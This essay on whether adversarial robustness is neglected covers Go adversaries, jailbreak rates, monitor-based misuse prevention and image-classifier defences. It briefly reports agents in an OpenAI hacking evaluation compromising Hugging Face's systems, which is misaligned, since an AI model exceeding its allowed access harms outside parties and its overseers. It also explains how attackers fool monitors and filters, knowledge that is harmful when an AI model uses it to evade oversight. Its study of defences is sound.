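| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring attack | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring attack with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Final adversary from those rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
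| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Program with a different type of network | Ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, which was new, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, and a rule against repeating an earlier board position then stops KataGo from capturing back. Training this adversary took 6% of the computation that had gone into the defended KataGo. The developer added examples of the gift attack and the newer ring attack to KataGo's training in February 2024, but the May 2024 version still lost most of its games to an adversary that made KataGo build a larger ring.

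For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against an adversary, trained the adversary against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. At moderate levels of search, each new KataGo usually beat every adversary it had already played. The different ring attacks would look almost the same to a person, but a defence against one often failed against another. The separately trained adversary in the table needed less than 5% of the defended program's total computation, although it rarely won once KataGo searched more deeply.

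The third defence replaced the network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which analyses the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods, and its developer suspected that this made large rings hard to judge. Tseng and colleagues trained a program with a vision transformer, a type of network that can compare distant points directly. With deep search, it played at about the level of the best human players, but the ring attack still beat it. Convolution was therefore not the cause, and they suggested that training by self-play may be, because large rings rarely arise in self-play and the program gets little practice with them.

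The defences still made KataGo harder to beat, and Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed attack took little computation. In the nine-round procedure, the attacking side used 18 times as much computation as the defending side. The other comparisons look more favourable to attackers because they include the computation used for KataGo's original training in the defended program's total.

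Tseng, McLean and Gleave worked for FAR.AI, which paid for their part from its general funds. IVADO and a Quebec public research fund supported Pelrine, and Wang had a Lightspeed grant.

Some mainstream researchers have since taken up the problem. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) at Academia Sinica in Taiwan combined convolutional and transformer layers, mainly to build a stronger player. Their program's win rate against a set of KataGo models rose from 53.6% to 60.9%. They also tested it against the ring attack, whose measured chance of success fell from 70.44% to 23.91%. That result comes from 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues, so it shows better resistance to a known attack. Tseng and colleagues' results suggest that a new adversary could succeed considerably more often.

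### Attacks that the defender did not foresee

The Go experiments illustrate a wider problem with adversarial training, which guarantees nothing against attacks it didn't include. An attack is unforeseen if the defender didn't expect it, whether or not it is limited to small changes to the input. A fair test of resistance to such attacks is to train a model on some types of attack and measure its accuracy on others.

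The nine-round Go experiment came close to such a test. The separately trained adversary had not taken part in any of the rounds, and it won 81% of its games against KataGo at 512 positions, so the defence carried over badly to an opponent KataGo had not faced. The result is worse because this adversary also used a ring attack. KataGo had faced ring attacks many times, and a new variant of a familiar attack should be easier to handle than a new type of attack.

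Image classifiers have similar problems. An attacker can stick a printed patch on an object or choose a real photograph that is hard to classify. FAR.AI cites work by Tramèr and colleagues (2019) showing that protection against small pixel changes can weaken protection against spatial changes such as rotation. If so, a defender can't simply add one defence after another. FAR.AI concluded in 2023 that nobody had an effective defence against unrestricted attacks outside toy settings.

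Defences do worse when attackers can change an image more, even if the type of attack stays the same. DensePure, then a leading defence, was mathematically guaranteed to label 77.8% of test photographs correctly under one very small limit on pixel changes. When the limit tripled, the guarantee covered only 54.6%, although a person still couldn't see the changes. That is lower than the roughly 62% of unaltered photographs that AlexNet labelled correctly in 2012.

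### Models that anyone can download

When a developer publishes a language model's weights, an attacker can train the model further on harmful examples until it stops refusing. A tamper-resistant model is one whose safeguards survive this kind of training. The goal can take the form of a minimax problem like the one for adversarial training:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{A\in\mathcal{A}}\; H\big(A(\theta)\big)$$

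Here $\theta$ stands for the published weights and $A$ for a procedure that alters them. The set $\mathcal{A}$ contains every procedure the attacker has the resources to run, and $H$ measures how much harmful help the altered model gives. The developer must also keep the model useful for ordinary work, since a model that can do nothing would satisfy the formula perfectly.

The inner step takes much more compute here than for images, because an attack on published weights is a whole training run rather than a set number of gradient steps on a picture. A defender can simulate only a few such runs, and the attacker can choose different examples or train for longer. Tamper resistance is therefore partly a problem of defending against unforeseen attacks.

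A partial defence is also worth less for a model that people can download than for a chatbot that runs on the developer's own computers. Suppose a defence raises the cost of removing a model's safeguards from $100 to $100,000. Most individuals would give up, but a single group that paid could post the altered model online. Once thousands of people have downloaded it, nobody can recall it, whereas the developer of a hosted chatbot can notice a new attack and block it.

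Companies may have little commercial incentive to study this attack. A company that keeps its weights private doesn't face it from ordinary users, and a company that publishes its weights may bear little of the resulting harm. This is some reason to expect neglect, but it doesn't show how many people work on the problem.

### Whether the neglect has a good reason

A threat model may have few researchers because it doesn't matter. One argument for this is that most adversarial examples reveal incompetence, and an incompetent system is unlikely to endanger humanity. FAR.AI accepted much of this, but replied that the fooled system need not be the dangerous one, since a highly capable system trained with an incompetent reward model could still learn to pursue the wrong goals.

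Hendrycks and Woodside list a different objection, that any two intelligent systems able to reason about each other will collude, so a helper's robustness would make no difference. This is much too strong in general, because many helpers only return a score and have no way to bargain.

A better objection is that the neglected problems are too hard. FAR.AI was "not currently aware of many neglected and tractable research directions" that could solve robustness within a few years. Go should have been an easy game to defend, because the attacker has few legal moves and the programs are already superhuman. Tseng and colleagues expected robustness to be even harder to achieve in open-ended uses. Their results make the problem look more important, but also make it less likely that another researcher will find a working defence.

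The neglect may also have causes other than difficulty. Large systems need computing power that most universities lack. Bounded changes to images are also easy to score, which suits researchers who have to publish. Unrestricted attacks have no equally simple measure, so Tseng and colleagues had to define their own. They asked whether a program makes losing mistakes that a person would avoid, how much computation an attacker needs for training, and how well extra search protects the program. A researcher who provides a usable measure for a neglected threat model could make it easier for others to study, even without solving it.

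Some useful work doesn't require a complete defence. FAR.AI proposed measuring how robustness and ordinary performance each improve as models grow. If performance improves faster, developers can't count on larger models to close the gap. Tseng and colleagues wanted ways to generate varied attacks with less computation, because finding attacks had taken up most of the computation in their nine-round defence.

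## The case that other safeguards matter more than robustness

A third position holds that other safeguards can make a model safe even if attackers can fool it, contrary to what the debate so far has mostly assumed. A bank can employ a cashier whom a skilled con artist could deceive if she needs a colleague's signature to pay out more than £500. If developers can put similar limits on AI models, even an uncrowded part of robustness research may be a poor choice for safety-motivated researchers.

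### Preventing misuse without robust models

In December 2023 two AI safety researchers, Aidan O'Gara and Ryan Greenblatt, discussed whether developers need robust models to prevent catastrophic misuse, such as a terrorist group using a chatbot to build a biological weapon. O'Gara thought robustness would help a great deal. He thought models might be able to cause serious harm within a few years, and jailbreaks already defeated the training meant to make models refuse. Undergraduates in an MIT class had used a jailbreak to get past ChatGPT's safeguards on bioweapons. An attack by Shah and colleagues (2023), which gets a model to adopt another persona, drew harmful answers from GPT-4 in 42.5% of attempts and from Claude 2 in 61%. After a decade of slow progress on defences, O'Gara wanted more people to work on them.

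His argument assumed that the most dangerous models would have private weights, because anyone with the weights can train the refusals away. It also assumed that potential attackers could query those models. He thought even a partial defence was worth having, since many attackers might lack the skill to go beyond a handwritten prompt.

Greenblatt agreed with almost all of this, but he thought developers could prevent catastrophes with models no more robust than GPT-4 or Claude 2. He pictured a small group of non-experts who would keep getting stuck while making a weapon and need the equivalent of many hours of expert advice. That would take hundreds of queries, possibly thousands, and each one would give the developer another chance to notice the group.

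Under his plan for biology, the developer would first remove material on subjects such as virology and synthetic biology from the training data, then check that the resulting model contained little knowledge of them. Customers who needed that knowledge would pay more for a separate model trained on the removed material, after submitting a passport or similar identification. Several AI monitors would score each exchange for signs of a plot or a jailbreak. Some would see only the question and others only the answer, so a trick that worked on one might not work on the rest. Human experts would then read roughly the most suspicious 1% of exchanges. The developer would permanently ban anyone the experts found trying to build a weapon and refer that person to the FBI. It would also ban anyone who attempted a jailbreak.

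The plan depends on keeping attackers from practicing. Someone who can try a thousand prompts and see which ones work has a good chance of finding a jailbreak. Greenblatt wanted the most important monitors to work silently, so that an attacker would learn an attempt had failed only when the developer closed the account. The identity check would make it hard to open another.

Greenblatt thought cybercrime needed a different plan, because he doubted that a developer could keep its main model from knowing how to hack or always demand identification from every customer. However, thousands of people already hack for a living, so a model would do harm mainly by making their work cheaper. He guessed that keeping criminals below 100,000 queries might be enough to keep the damage below $100 million. If so, the developer could miss many of their queries and still prevent a disaster.

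### How much repeated detection helps

Suppose a plot needs $n$ queries, the monitors flag each one with probability $p$, and the flags are independent of each other. The chance of catching the plot is

$$P = 1-(1-p)^n$$

Greenblatt assumed that a plot involves $n = 100$ dangerous queries and that a monitor catches each with probability $p = 0.05$ while sending only 0.1% of innocent queries to human reviewers. The chance of missing all 100 is $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%, so the developer catches the plot about 99.4% of the time. A monitor that misses 19 out of 20 dangerous queries would be useless for blocking single answers, but it's good enough to detect a plot that involves this many.

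The result is sensitive to both assumptions. In every row of this table, the monitors flag an average of 5% of dangerous queries.

| Queries needed | How the monitors perform | Chance of catching the plot |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% on each query, independently | 99.4% |
| 30 | 5% on each query, independently | 78.5% |
| 5 | 5% on each query, independently | 22.6% |
| 100 | A third of plotters evade them every time; they flag 7.5% of the other plotters' queries | 66.6% |
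| 100 | 95% of plotters evade them every time; they flag every query from the rest | 5% |

An attacker with one reliable way to disguise requests can use it on all 100 queries, so the developer gets hardly more chances to catch them than with a single query. Silent monitoring makes such a method harder to find, but not impossible. The attacker could develop it on another company's model, since attacks often transfer between models, or get it from someone else.

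Greenblatt relied on the variety of monitors to prevent this, and he proposed a test. A team of biologists and language-model experts who know the general design of the safeguards would make a moderate number of varied dangerous queries, such as 50. The plan passes only if the team almost always gets caught. The test directly measures the chance of catching a whole plot, without assuming independence.

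Plots that need only a few answers from a model are harder to deal with. Greenblatt acknowledged that a model might provide dangerous help in one to thirty excellent answers. He doubted that this would be much use for a biological weapon, but thought the disagreement might depend on this question. He later expanded his argument in *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AIs*, where a commenter agreed that layers of safeguards were the best near-term answer but asked about systems that outperform human experts, such as a drug-discovery program that is also good at finding toxic substances. A single output from such a system might be enough to cause harm. Greenblatt suggested that a person could screen every request to such a narrow tool, though the case still worried him.

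The risk also grows with the number of plotters. If 200 groups each have a 0.6% chance of escaping notice, there is about a 70% chance that at least one does. Greenblatt proposed treating the first few cases as a warning. If the FBI had more than three open investigations into attempts to build bioweapons with the developer's models, the developer would have to shut the service or pay for enough extra review to cut the failure rate to a fifth of its previous level. That could work if the groups appeared one after another, but not if many started at once.

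The 99.4% figure also depends on human reviewers recognising every dangerous query the monitors send them, and doing so before the plotters finish. Greenblatt suggested pausing accounts that the monitors had flagged repeatedly, which would help with the delay but not with reviewers who mistake a question about weapons for one about vaccines.

### The cost of human review

O'Gara replied that the plan still used automated monitors, which attackers could fool. The only way to avoid this would be for people to read everything. He imagined a ChatGPT subscriber who pays $20 a month and sends ten queries a day, or 300 a month. At 15 seconds each, reading them takes an hour and a quarter. That costs $6.25 a month at a wage of $5 an hour, and $18.75 at $15 an hour, nearly the whole subscription. He also estimated that checking about 3 trillion Google searches a year at a cent each would cost $30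 billion, roughly two-thirds of his estimate of the profit from search.

An automated monitor that could safely discard 99% of queries would reduce the $6.25 to about six cents. But attacks on detection systems often succeed at least half the time, so O'Gara expected a monitor like this to miss too much. Having the monitor read the model's answers instead of the user's questions doesn't solve this, because an attacker can ask the model to include text that fools the monitor.

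Greenblatt thought this set the wrong standard. The monitors only have to rank queries by suspicion well enough that 5% of the dangerous ones land in the 0.1% that people read. Reading 0.1% of the subscriber's queries at O'Gara's wage and speed would cost less than a cent a month. But proper review by an expert paid $100 an hour, at ten minutes per flagged query, would cost $5 a month, nearly as much as having a cheap reader skim everything. This may be affordable for a specialised biology service that charges higher prices, but it would be hard to justify for every user of a chatbot.

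O'Gara accepted that Claude 2 could probably meet Greenblatt's standard, but he worried that attacks would improve, especially once models accepted images, which are easier to manipulate than text. Greenblatt answered that some monitors could judge only the text of the model's answer. Hiding information from a monitor gives attackers fewer ways to fool it, but also makes the answer harder to judge.

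By the end, the two mainly disagreed about how much robustness the monitors would need in future. Greenblatt's plan still requires some, but the monitors would only have to catch one dangerous query in twenty, rather than stop nearly every attack. Neither could point to a public test of the whole plan. O'Gara suggested building one in which 100 of a trillion queries are malicious and the defender has a limited budget to pay people to check the queries it selects. A robustness researcher would be well suited to that project, even though its purpose is to find out how little robustness a developer needs.

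### Value to the field and to one person

O'Gara's second reply was that he had argued only that robustness should count as useful safety research, not that it was the best choice for any particular person. He expected the field to grow to perhaps 10,000 people within the decade, and thought a field of that size could have room for a direction that a group of a dozen should pass over. He worried that the field's favourite topics, mainly interpretability and scalable oversight, couldn't absorb so many newcomers. Greenblatt agreed with basically all of this.

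Robustness research can be a poor priority for a small field and still belong in a large one. A village practice with three doctors has no use for a hand surgeon, but a national health service with 10,000 doctors needs several. A medical student choosing a specialty also needs to know whether the service is currently short of hand surgeons. Similarly, showing that robustness belongs in a large field doesn't show that the field needs another person working on it.

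O'Gara thought adversarial robustness should make up no more than roughly 5% or 10% of the research that safety-focused people were then producing. In the LessWrong count of conference papers, it accounts for about 13% of AI safety papers since 2019. That count includes work by mainstream researchers, so it doesn't show that safety-motivated people have passed his limit. Still, the figure suggests that his argument supports particular projects more than general recruitment to the field. He singled out work that draws more people to the problem or directs them to more useful parts of it.

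### Limiting the damage from a fooled model

Greenblatt's safeguards target human attackers. Bans and identity checks do not stop a training process from exploiting the errors of a reward model or another AI overseer. For that problem, FAR.AI prefers fault-tolerant alignment, which is meant to work even if some models can be fooled.

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* explains the idea by analogy with computer security. Improving robustness is like fixing flaws in a program, while fault-tolerant alignment is like restricting what the program is allowed to do. A photo viewer that can't use the network can't send anyone's files to a stranger, even if it has a serious flaw. Some trusted core must remain, but a small core is easier to secure than a large, complex system.

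For AI, this means separating the main system from its helpers wherever possible. If a tool only inspects the main system for hidden faults, the main system should have no way to query it, and developers should not train on its results. They could also use several different kinds of checks. If three checks each miss a dangerous model 20% of the time and their errors are independent, all three miss it only 0.8% of the time. As with Greenblatt's monitors, a single way of fooling every check would remove this advantage. FAR.AI therefore suggested combining very different checks, such as testing a model's behaviour and studying its internal workings.

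A reward model can't be isolated in this way, since the main system learns from its scores. For this case, FAR.AI proposed limiting how strongly training optimizes for a high score. One method is to have a model trained on human examples produce $N$ answers, and then use the highest-scoring one. If the model produces an answer that fools the reward model with probability $q$, the chance of choosing such an answer is at most $Nq$, because at least one of the $N$ answers must fool the reward model. With $q$ at one in a million and $N$ at 16, the risk is at most 16 in a million. Ordinary reinforcement learning has no such simple limit, because it can make a once-rare answer very common. FAR.AI cites Gao and colleagues (2022) as finding that this method performs about as well as reinforcement learning, but it takes too much computation when $N$ is large.

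Another proposal is to periodically return the main system to an earlier version and resume its training with the latest overseer. The overseer would then only have to avoid falling for the same trick repeatedly, which is easier than resisting every trick the first time. If the retrained system turned out very different from the version it replaced, this might also reveal that the replaced version had been exploiting the earlier overseer.

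These were only proposals in 2023. People who know how to attack models would still be useful, because someone has to find out whether supposedly independent checks fail together.

Developers already limit models' privileges in simpler ways. While preparing GPT-6 Astra in August 2026, OpenAI introduced isolated test environments and restricted the network and tool access of its more capable models. It had tightened its controls after agents in one of its hacking evaluations compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Isolation can also fail, so researchers who choose to work on it instead of robustness still face a difficult security problem.

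### Who may use the strongest models

The strongest models of 2026 give some evidence of which safeguards developers choose. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concludes that GPT-6 Astra, with the right tools and access, could find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without human guidance. Anthropic judged that its Mythos-class models could make cyberattacks substantially easier and cheaper. Each company offers the same underlying model with different safeguards for different customers.

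| Version | Who can use it | Main protection against misuse |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, standard | Ordinary customers | Refusals, classifiers and monitoring |
| GPT-6 Astra, reduced refusals | Organisations approved for OpenAI's Daybreak Red tier | Vetting, access controls and monitoring |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Ordinary customers | Classifiers that block or limit risky uses |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Vetted security and life-science organisations | Vetting and, by default, 30 days of stored data for safety monitoring |

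OpenAI's rules for restricted access resemble Greenblatt's plan. Individuals who apply for Daybreak Blue, the lower tier, must be adults, have a paid account, prove their identity and use a physical security key. Even then, they get fewer refusals only on some models other than Astra, which keeps its standard safeguards for them. OpenAI said in September that Blue users would later get access to Astra's advanced hacking capabilities, but its current rules reserve that access for Red, the higher tier, which individuals can't apply for. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI puts its money where its mouth is*, the two tiers together serve about 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces.

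Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says that security teams and life scientists apply through separate verification programmes. In October 2026 Anthropic replaced the single level of access in its *Cyber Verification Program* with three tiers.

Access restrictions don't protect the versions that everyone can use. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, so the dangerous skills remain in the version available to ordinary customers. Greenblatt had wanted to keep dangerous biology out of the general model altogether. OpenAI comes closer to this with GPT-6 Cyber, a separate model that only approved organisations can use, but standard Astra is also highly capable. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the broadly released version will review and patch code but refuses to write a working demonstration of an attack. For ordinary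 customers, both companies therefore still depend on a model or its filters to resist jailbreaks.

Repeated attempts can help an attacker. In OpenAI's tests of hacking-related jailbreaks, Astra itself refused 91.5% of requests. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success and failures had no consequences, an attacker would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 tries. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) points out that production classifiers make success much harder. But detection also matters, because repeated attempts give the developer more chances to catch the attacker. If each attempt also had a 5% chance of exposing the attacker, the developer would catch 64% of those who made 20 attempts.

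Anthropic and OpenAI both try to detect misuse as well as make their models resist it. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent every general-purpose jailbreak, and aims to make the remaining ones take enough time and effort that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale. OpenAI applies stricter refusals to accounts it considers risky and looks for signs of abuse across their conversations.

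However, when Fable 5 came out in June 2026, Anthropic rerouted requests flagged by its filters to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, and told the user each time. Greenblatt had suggested the same kind of rerouting, but warned that it would let attackers learn which requests the filters catch. Telling users is fairer to honest customers, who would otherwise get a worse answer without knowing why, but it makes the filters' robustness more important.

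Broad filters also inconvenience legitimate users. At launch, Anthropic rerouted most requests about biology and chemistry. By September it had adjusted the filters so that they would interrupt 85% fewer medical and biology questions, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). A filter that blocks a whole subject doesn't have to distinguish harmless requests from dangerous ones, but once it allows most questions on that subject, an attacker can more easily disguise a dangerous one.

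None of these controls works once a developer publishes a model's weights. Greenblatt acknowledged this in a note to his post, and *Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk* makes the same point.

For models that stay on a developer's computers, the value of better filters depends on what the developer would do without them. Anthropic gave its first Mythos model only to selected organisations in April 2026, and released Fable 5 to everyone in June, once it judged its new filters strong enough. The stronger filters mainly allowed more people to use the model. If Anthropic would otherwise have kept the model restricted, a safety-motivated researcher who helped build them would have done more for customers than for safety. If competition would have pushed Anthropic to release the model anyway, the same work would have prevented harm.

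## How much one more researcher adds to a large field

A simple formula gives a number for how much less a newcomer adds to a crowded field than to a neglected one, but it fails in several cases that matter for adversarial robustness.

### Why returns might be logarithmic

Writers in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, often assume that research has logarithmic returns. This means that every doubling of effort brings about the same benefit, however much effort there already is. If $N$ is the number of researchers, $B$ the benefit of their work and $k$ a constant that is larger for more important and more tractable problems, then

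$$B = k\ln N \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{dB}{dN} = \frac{k}{N}$$

The second expression is the marginal value of a researcher. Growing from 100 people to 200 is worth as much as growing from 5,000 to 10,000, so one more person adds fifty times as much to a field of 100 as to a field of 5,000, if $k$ is the same for both.

In *Part 4* of a series on research priorities, Owen Cotton-Barratt (2015) described a "law of logarithmic returns", under which a field's progress grows with the logarithm of the total work put into it. He meant "law" loosely, as in Moore's law. Suppose a field has ten problems that each take one year of work, ten that each take ten years and ten that each take a hundred, and all the solutions are equally valuable. Researchers who start with the easiest problems will solve the first ten in 10 years of work, the next ten in another 100 and the last ten in another 1,000.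 Total work has to grow about tenfold for each new batch of ten solutions.

The argument assumes that problems vary in difficulty by several orders of magnitude, that harder problems aren't generally more valuable, and that no single discovery is worth far more than the rest.

Researchers don't know in advance which problems are easy, so Cotton-Barratt compared two extremes. In one, they know everything and always choose the problem with the best ratio of benefit to cost. In the other, they know nothing and work on every problem at once. Returns were roughly logarithmic in both cases, but less exactly in the second. He tried the second case on 100 problems, each 5% harder than the one before. When total effort rose from 200 units to 1,000, the marginal return fell to about a quarter, compared with a fifth on a logarithmic curve. The fit was worse near the end of the list, where doubling the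 effort to 2,000 units reduced the marginal return by a factor of only 1.4 instead of 2.

Historical evidence loosely fits logarithmic returns. Nicholas Rescher observed in a 1978 book on scientific progress that first-rate discoveries accumulate at a steady rate while the resources spent on science grow exponentially, as they would if returns were logarithmic. Cotton-Barratt points to a similar pattern in new drug approvals in the United States, though he says it may have other causes. He also cites a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler, who found a logarithmic pattern in mature fields but a square-root pattern in young ones. When a field grows from 100 people to 10,000, the value of a newcomer falls tenfold under a square root and a hundredfold under a logarithm, so crowding may matter less in a young field. However, Wagner-Döbler counted first-rate contributors, which is an uncertain measure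 of progress.

Counting current researchers is also only a rough measure of neglect, because past work uses up easy problems too. Suppose two problems each have 100 researchers, but one group has worked for ten years and the other for one, giving totals of 1,000 and 100 researcher-years. By the logarithmic formula, a newcomer's first year adds about ten times as much to the younger problem, although the two look equally neglected by head count. Researchers have studied small changes to images since 2013, so a head count probably understates how much of the easy work is already done.

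### Adding the carry-over share

The formula needs a decision about whom to count. Let $n$ be the number of people who already work directly on the threat model that a safety-motivated researcher cares about, and $M$ the number of mainstream researchers who work on other threat models. Let $t$ be the carry-over share, the fraction of mainstream effort that also helps with the threat model she cares about. If that help is worth as much as $tM$ extra people working on it directly, then

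$$B = k\ln(n + tM) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{value of one more person} \approx \frac{k}{n+tM}$$

This extension is only an illustration, as are the numbers in the table, which use $n = 100$ and $M = 5,000$. That value of $M$ is towards the upper end of what the paper counts would suggest.

| Carry-over share $t$ | Equivalent number of people, $n + tM$ | Value of one more person |
|---|---|---|
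| 0 | 100 | $k/100$ |
| 0.02 | 200 | $k/200$ |
| 0.2 | 1,100 | $k/1{,}100$ |
| 1 | 5,100 | $k/5{,}100$ |

Readers who think the field is crowded can use the bottom row, and those who think it studies the wrong attacks can use the top row. Their estimates will differ by a factor of 51, even though they agree on how many people work on each topic.

Most of that difference comes from low values of $t$. Raising carry-over from zero to 20% reduces the newcomer's value elevenfold, while raising it from 20% to 100% reduces it by less than a factor of five. A carry-over share of 2% is enough to halve her value, because the other 4,950 researchers then together contribute as much as everyone who works on the problem directly. Someone who read fifty mainstream papers and found only one that helps could easily miss this and conclude that the field is irrelevant.

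Carry-over matters even more for very small groups. If only 20 people work on a threat model directly, a 2% carry-over share raises the equivalent number to 120 and cuts a newcomer's value to a sixth of what it would be without carry-over. A head count of 20 is therefore weak evidence of neglect unless the carry-over share $t$ is close to zero.

80,000 Hours discusses the same problem under the name "indirect effort". Few people study how to prevent ageing itself, but many biomedical researchers answer related questions, and most progress on ageing has probably come from them. 80,000 Hours usually counts only direct effort and then lowers its estimate of how solvable the problem is. This gives the same answer as the formula, because

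$$\frac{k}{n+tM} = \frac{k}{n}\times\frac{n}{n+tM}$$

The first factor is the value from counting direct effort alone, and the second corrects for indirect effort. When $t$ is 0.02, the correction is one half. Forgetting the correction would wrongly make every row of the table $k/100$.

The constant $k$ can matter as much as the number of people. According to *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the problems that people spend time analysing differ in tractability by a factor of 100 to 1,000. That is larger than the whole range in the table. A newcomer who knew $t$ exactly could still choose badly if she misjudged which problems can be solved.

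### How many safety-motivated researchers there are

A tally from September 2025 gives an idea of how large $n$ could be. Its compiler used web searches and an AI research tool to find organisations that work on technical AI safety, and estimated each one's full-time staff from its website. The list came to 70 organisations and 645 people, 620 of them at organisations still active. The compiler rounded this to 600, twice a 2022 estimate of about 300, and fitted a growth rate of 21% a year.

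The tally counts people at known safety organisations, which only approximates the number of safety-motivated researchers. It leaves out academics who work on safety without calling it that. A member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI said the group had about 18 technical researchers, not the 10 in the table. The table also overcounts by listing Apart Research twice, with 10 people in one row and 40 in the other.

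The tally has no separate category for adversarial robustness. The compiler put some of it under miscellaneous research, together with scalable oversight and jailbreaks. Five organisations labelled "AI security" have 21 people in total, but much of their work may concern other kinds of attack. If the share working on robustness were 13%, as in the LessWrong count of conference papers, that would be about 80 of the 600 people. O'Gara's suggested limit of 5% to 10% would give 30 to 60.

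The invented figure of 100 is therefore about right for safety-motivated work on robustness as a whole, and too high for a narrower subject such as the robustness of reward models. But $n$ should also include mainstream researchers who work on the same threat model, and they would not show up in any tally of organisations.

Growth also matters, because a group of 100 that grows by 21% a year gains another member about every 19 days. Cotton-Barratt stresses that work left undone today will probably get done later, so doing it now mostly makes the results arrive sooner. Joining a fast-growing field is therefore worth a lot only if the results are needed soon.

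### Where the formula fails

A problem may have few researchers because other people have good reasons to avoid it. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers an extreme case in which all funders share the same values and know how useful each problem is. They would move money to wherever it did the most good until an extra dollar did equally well everywhere. Suppose problem A has a $k$ fifty times that of problem B, and the funders support 5,000 researchers on A and 100 on B. A newcomer would then add as much to A as to B, but someone who saw only the head counts would think a newcomer could add fifty times as much to B.

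Real funders are not that well informed or united, so an outsider can still learn something from the size of a field. But she learns less when the people who avoid a problem know more about it than she does. The post recommends looking for problems that others neglect because they value the result less. An army's absence is no evidence about whether the problem can be solved, because an army has little reason to care whether a reward model overrates confident answers. But if machine learning researchers had tried to make a robust reward model and given up, their absence would be a warning.

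The post also questions whether returns diminish at all. A firm whose costs fall as it grows can expand and undercut its competitors until its costs stop falling, so economists expect most firms in a competitive market to have passed that point. Research groups don't face the same pressure, because donors can't easily tell when a larger group would do better work, so some may stay too small. If a credible attack on a large model takes five people with different skills, the fifth person to join adds much more than the fourth. 80,000 Hours thinks such increasing returns are more likely within an organisation than across a whole problem. For a newcomer to a tiny field, the choice of team therefore matters more than the number of people in the field.

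80,000 Hours estimates that the top performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times the impact of the median, a difference the formula ignores. At a carry-over share of 0.2, someone ten times as productive as the median would add $k/110$, nearly as much as a median researcher would add with no carry-over. Her productivity is a reason to join this field only if she would be less exceptional in others. A programmer who would be ten times as productive as the median in every field should still prefer the less crowded one.

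Mainstream work may also make a newcomer more productive. In the formula, any help from mainstream researchers lowers the value she adds, because they get to the easy results first. But if they have written a free library of attacks that saves her six months, she can do more than she could have done alone. Tools that carry over help her more than finished results do, but the formula uses a single $t$ for both.

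Shared bottlenecks have the opposite effect. Suppose 200 people each propose one defence a year, and 15 people can test them properly, at ten defences a year each. Fifty defences go untested each year, so a 201st proposer would only add another untested defence. A 16th tester would mean ten more defences tested, yet the formula gives both newcomers the same value.

Finally, the formula assumes that effort produces progress. Defences for image classifiers offer the longest record against which to check this.

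### The record of image-classifier defences

Nicholas Carlini presented the field's record as a cautionary tale in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk to AI alignment researchers. He said the field had written more than 9,000 papers in ten years and had made very limited progress on one small problem.

He thought the problem should have been unusually easy to study. People have to look for flaws in an ordinary compiled program one at a time. In an image classifier, they can find flaws automatically with the same gradient calculations used in training, so anyone able to train the model should be able to test it.

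To show why so many published defences still fail, Carlini tested one recently published at a leading computer-security conference. The defended model classified 92% of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. When he ran the attack that the defence's inventors had supplied, accuracy on a sample of pictures rose to 100%. An attack should lower accuracy, so this was a sign that something was wrong with the test. Carlini changed one character in the code to reverse the attack's direction, and accuracy fell to 5%.

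Larger checks gave the same result. In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner fully got past six of nine recently published defences and partly got past a seventh. Two years later, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues got past all thirteen they examined.

Carlini also looked at the best defences, since a field can be strong even if it produces weak papers. He plotted the highest robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 over time, measured with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks introduced in 2020. Progress had been roughly steady until then, and at that rate accuracy would have reached about 90% by the time of his talk. Instead, it levelled off for the next four years.

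Slower progress alone would not contradict the logarithmic formula. Carlini's list of papers had just over 1,000 entries in late 2019, so the literature grew about ninefold between then and the talk. Under logarithmic returns, that should have brought as much progress as the earlier growth from about 110 papers to 1,000. The plateau suggests it brought considerably less. However, most of the later papers weren't attempts to raise robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, so the effort that went into raising it must have grown less than ninefold. That score also doesn't measure the field's other results, such as the same researchers learning how to test defences properly.

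Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, argue that language models have made the situation worse. They examine six kinds of problem, including jailbreaks, planted backdoors and attempts to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, and find that success is harder to define in each than it was for image classifiers.

Testing has become harder too. If a defence screens answers with the same language model that the testers use to judge harm, it will get a perfect score, because it blocks every answer the judge would have marked as harmful. The test will miss any harmful answer that the model fails to recognise. Other judges overcount successful attacks by including any answer that isn't a refusal, even if it's useless to the attacker. Companies also update their models without announcing it, so another team may be unable to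 repeat a result.

Carlini made a similar comparison in his talk. He said he could tell within two days whether a new defence for an image classifier worked, but he didn't think anyone could do this for a language model. He said text might be the easier problem, since a prompt has far fewer possible variations than a picture with a million continuous values, but that he would have no way of knowing if someone solved it.

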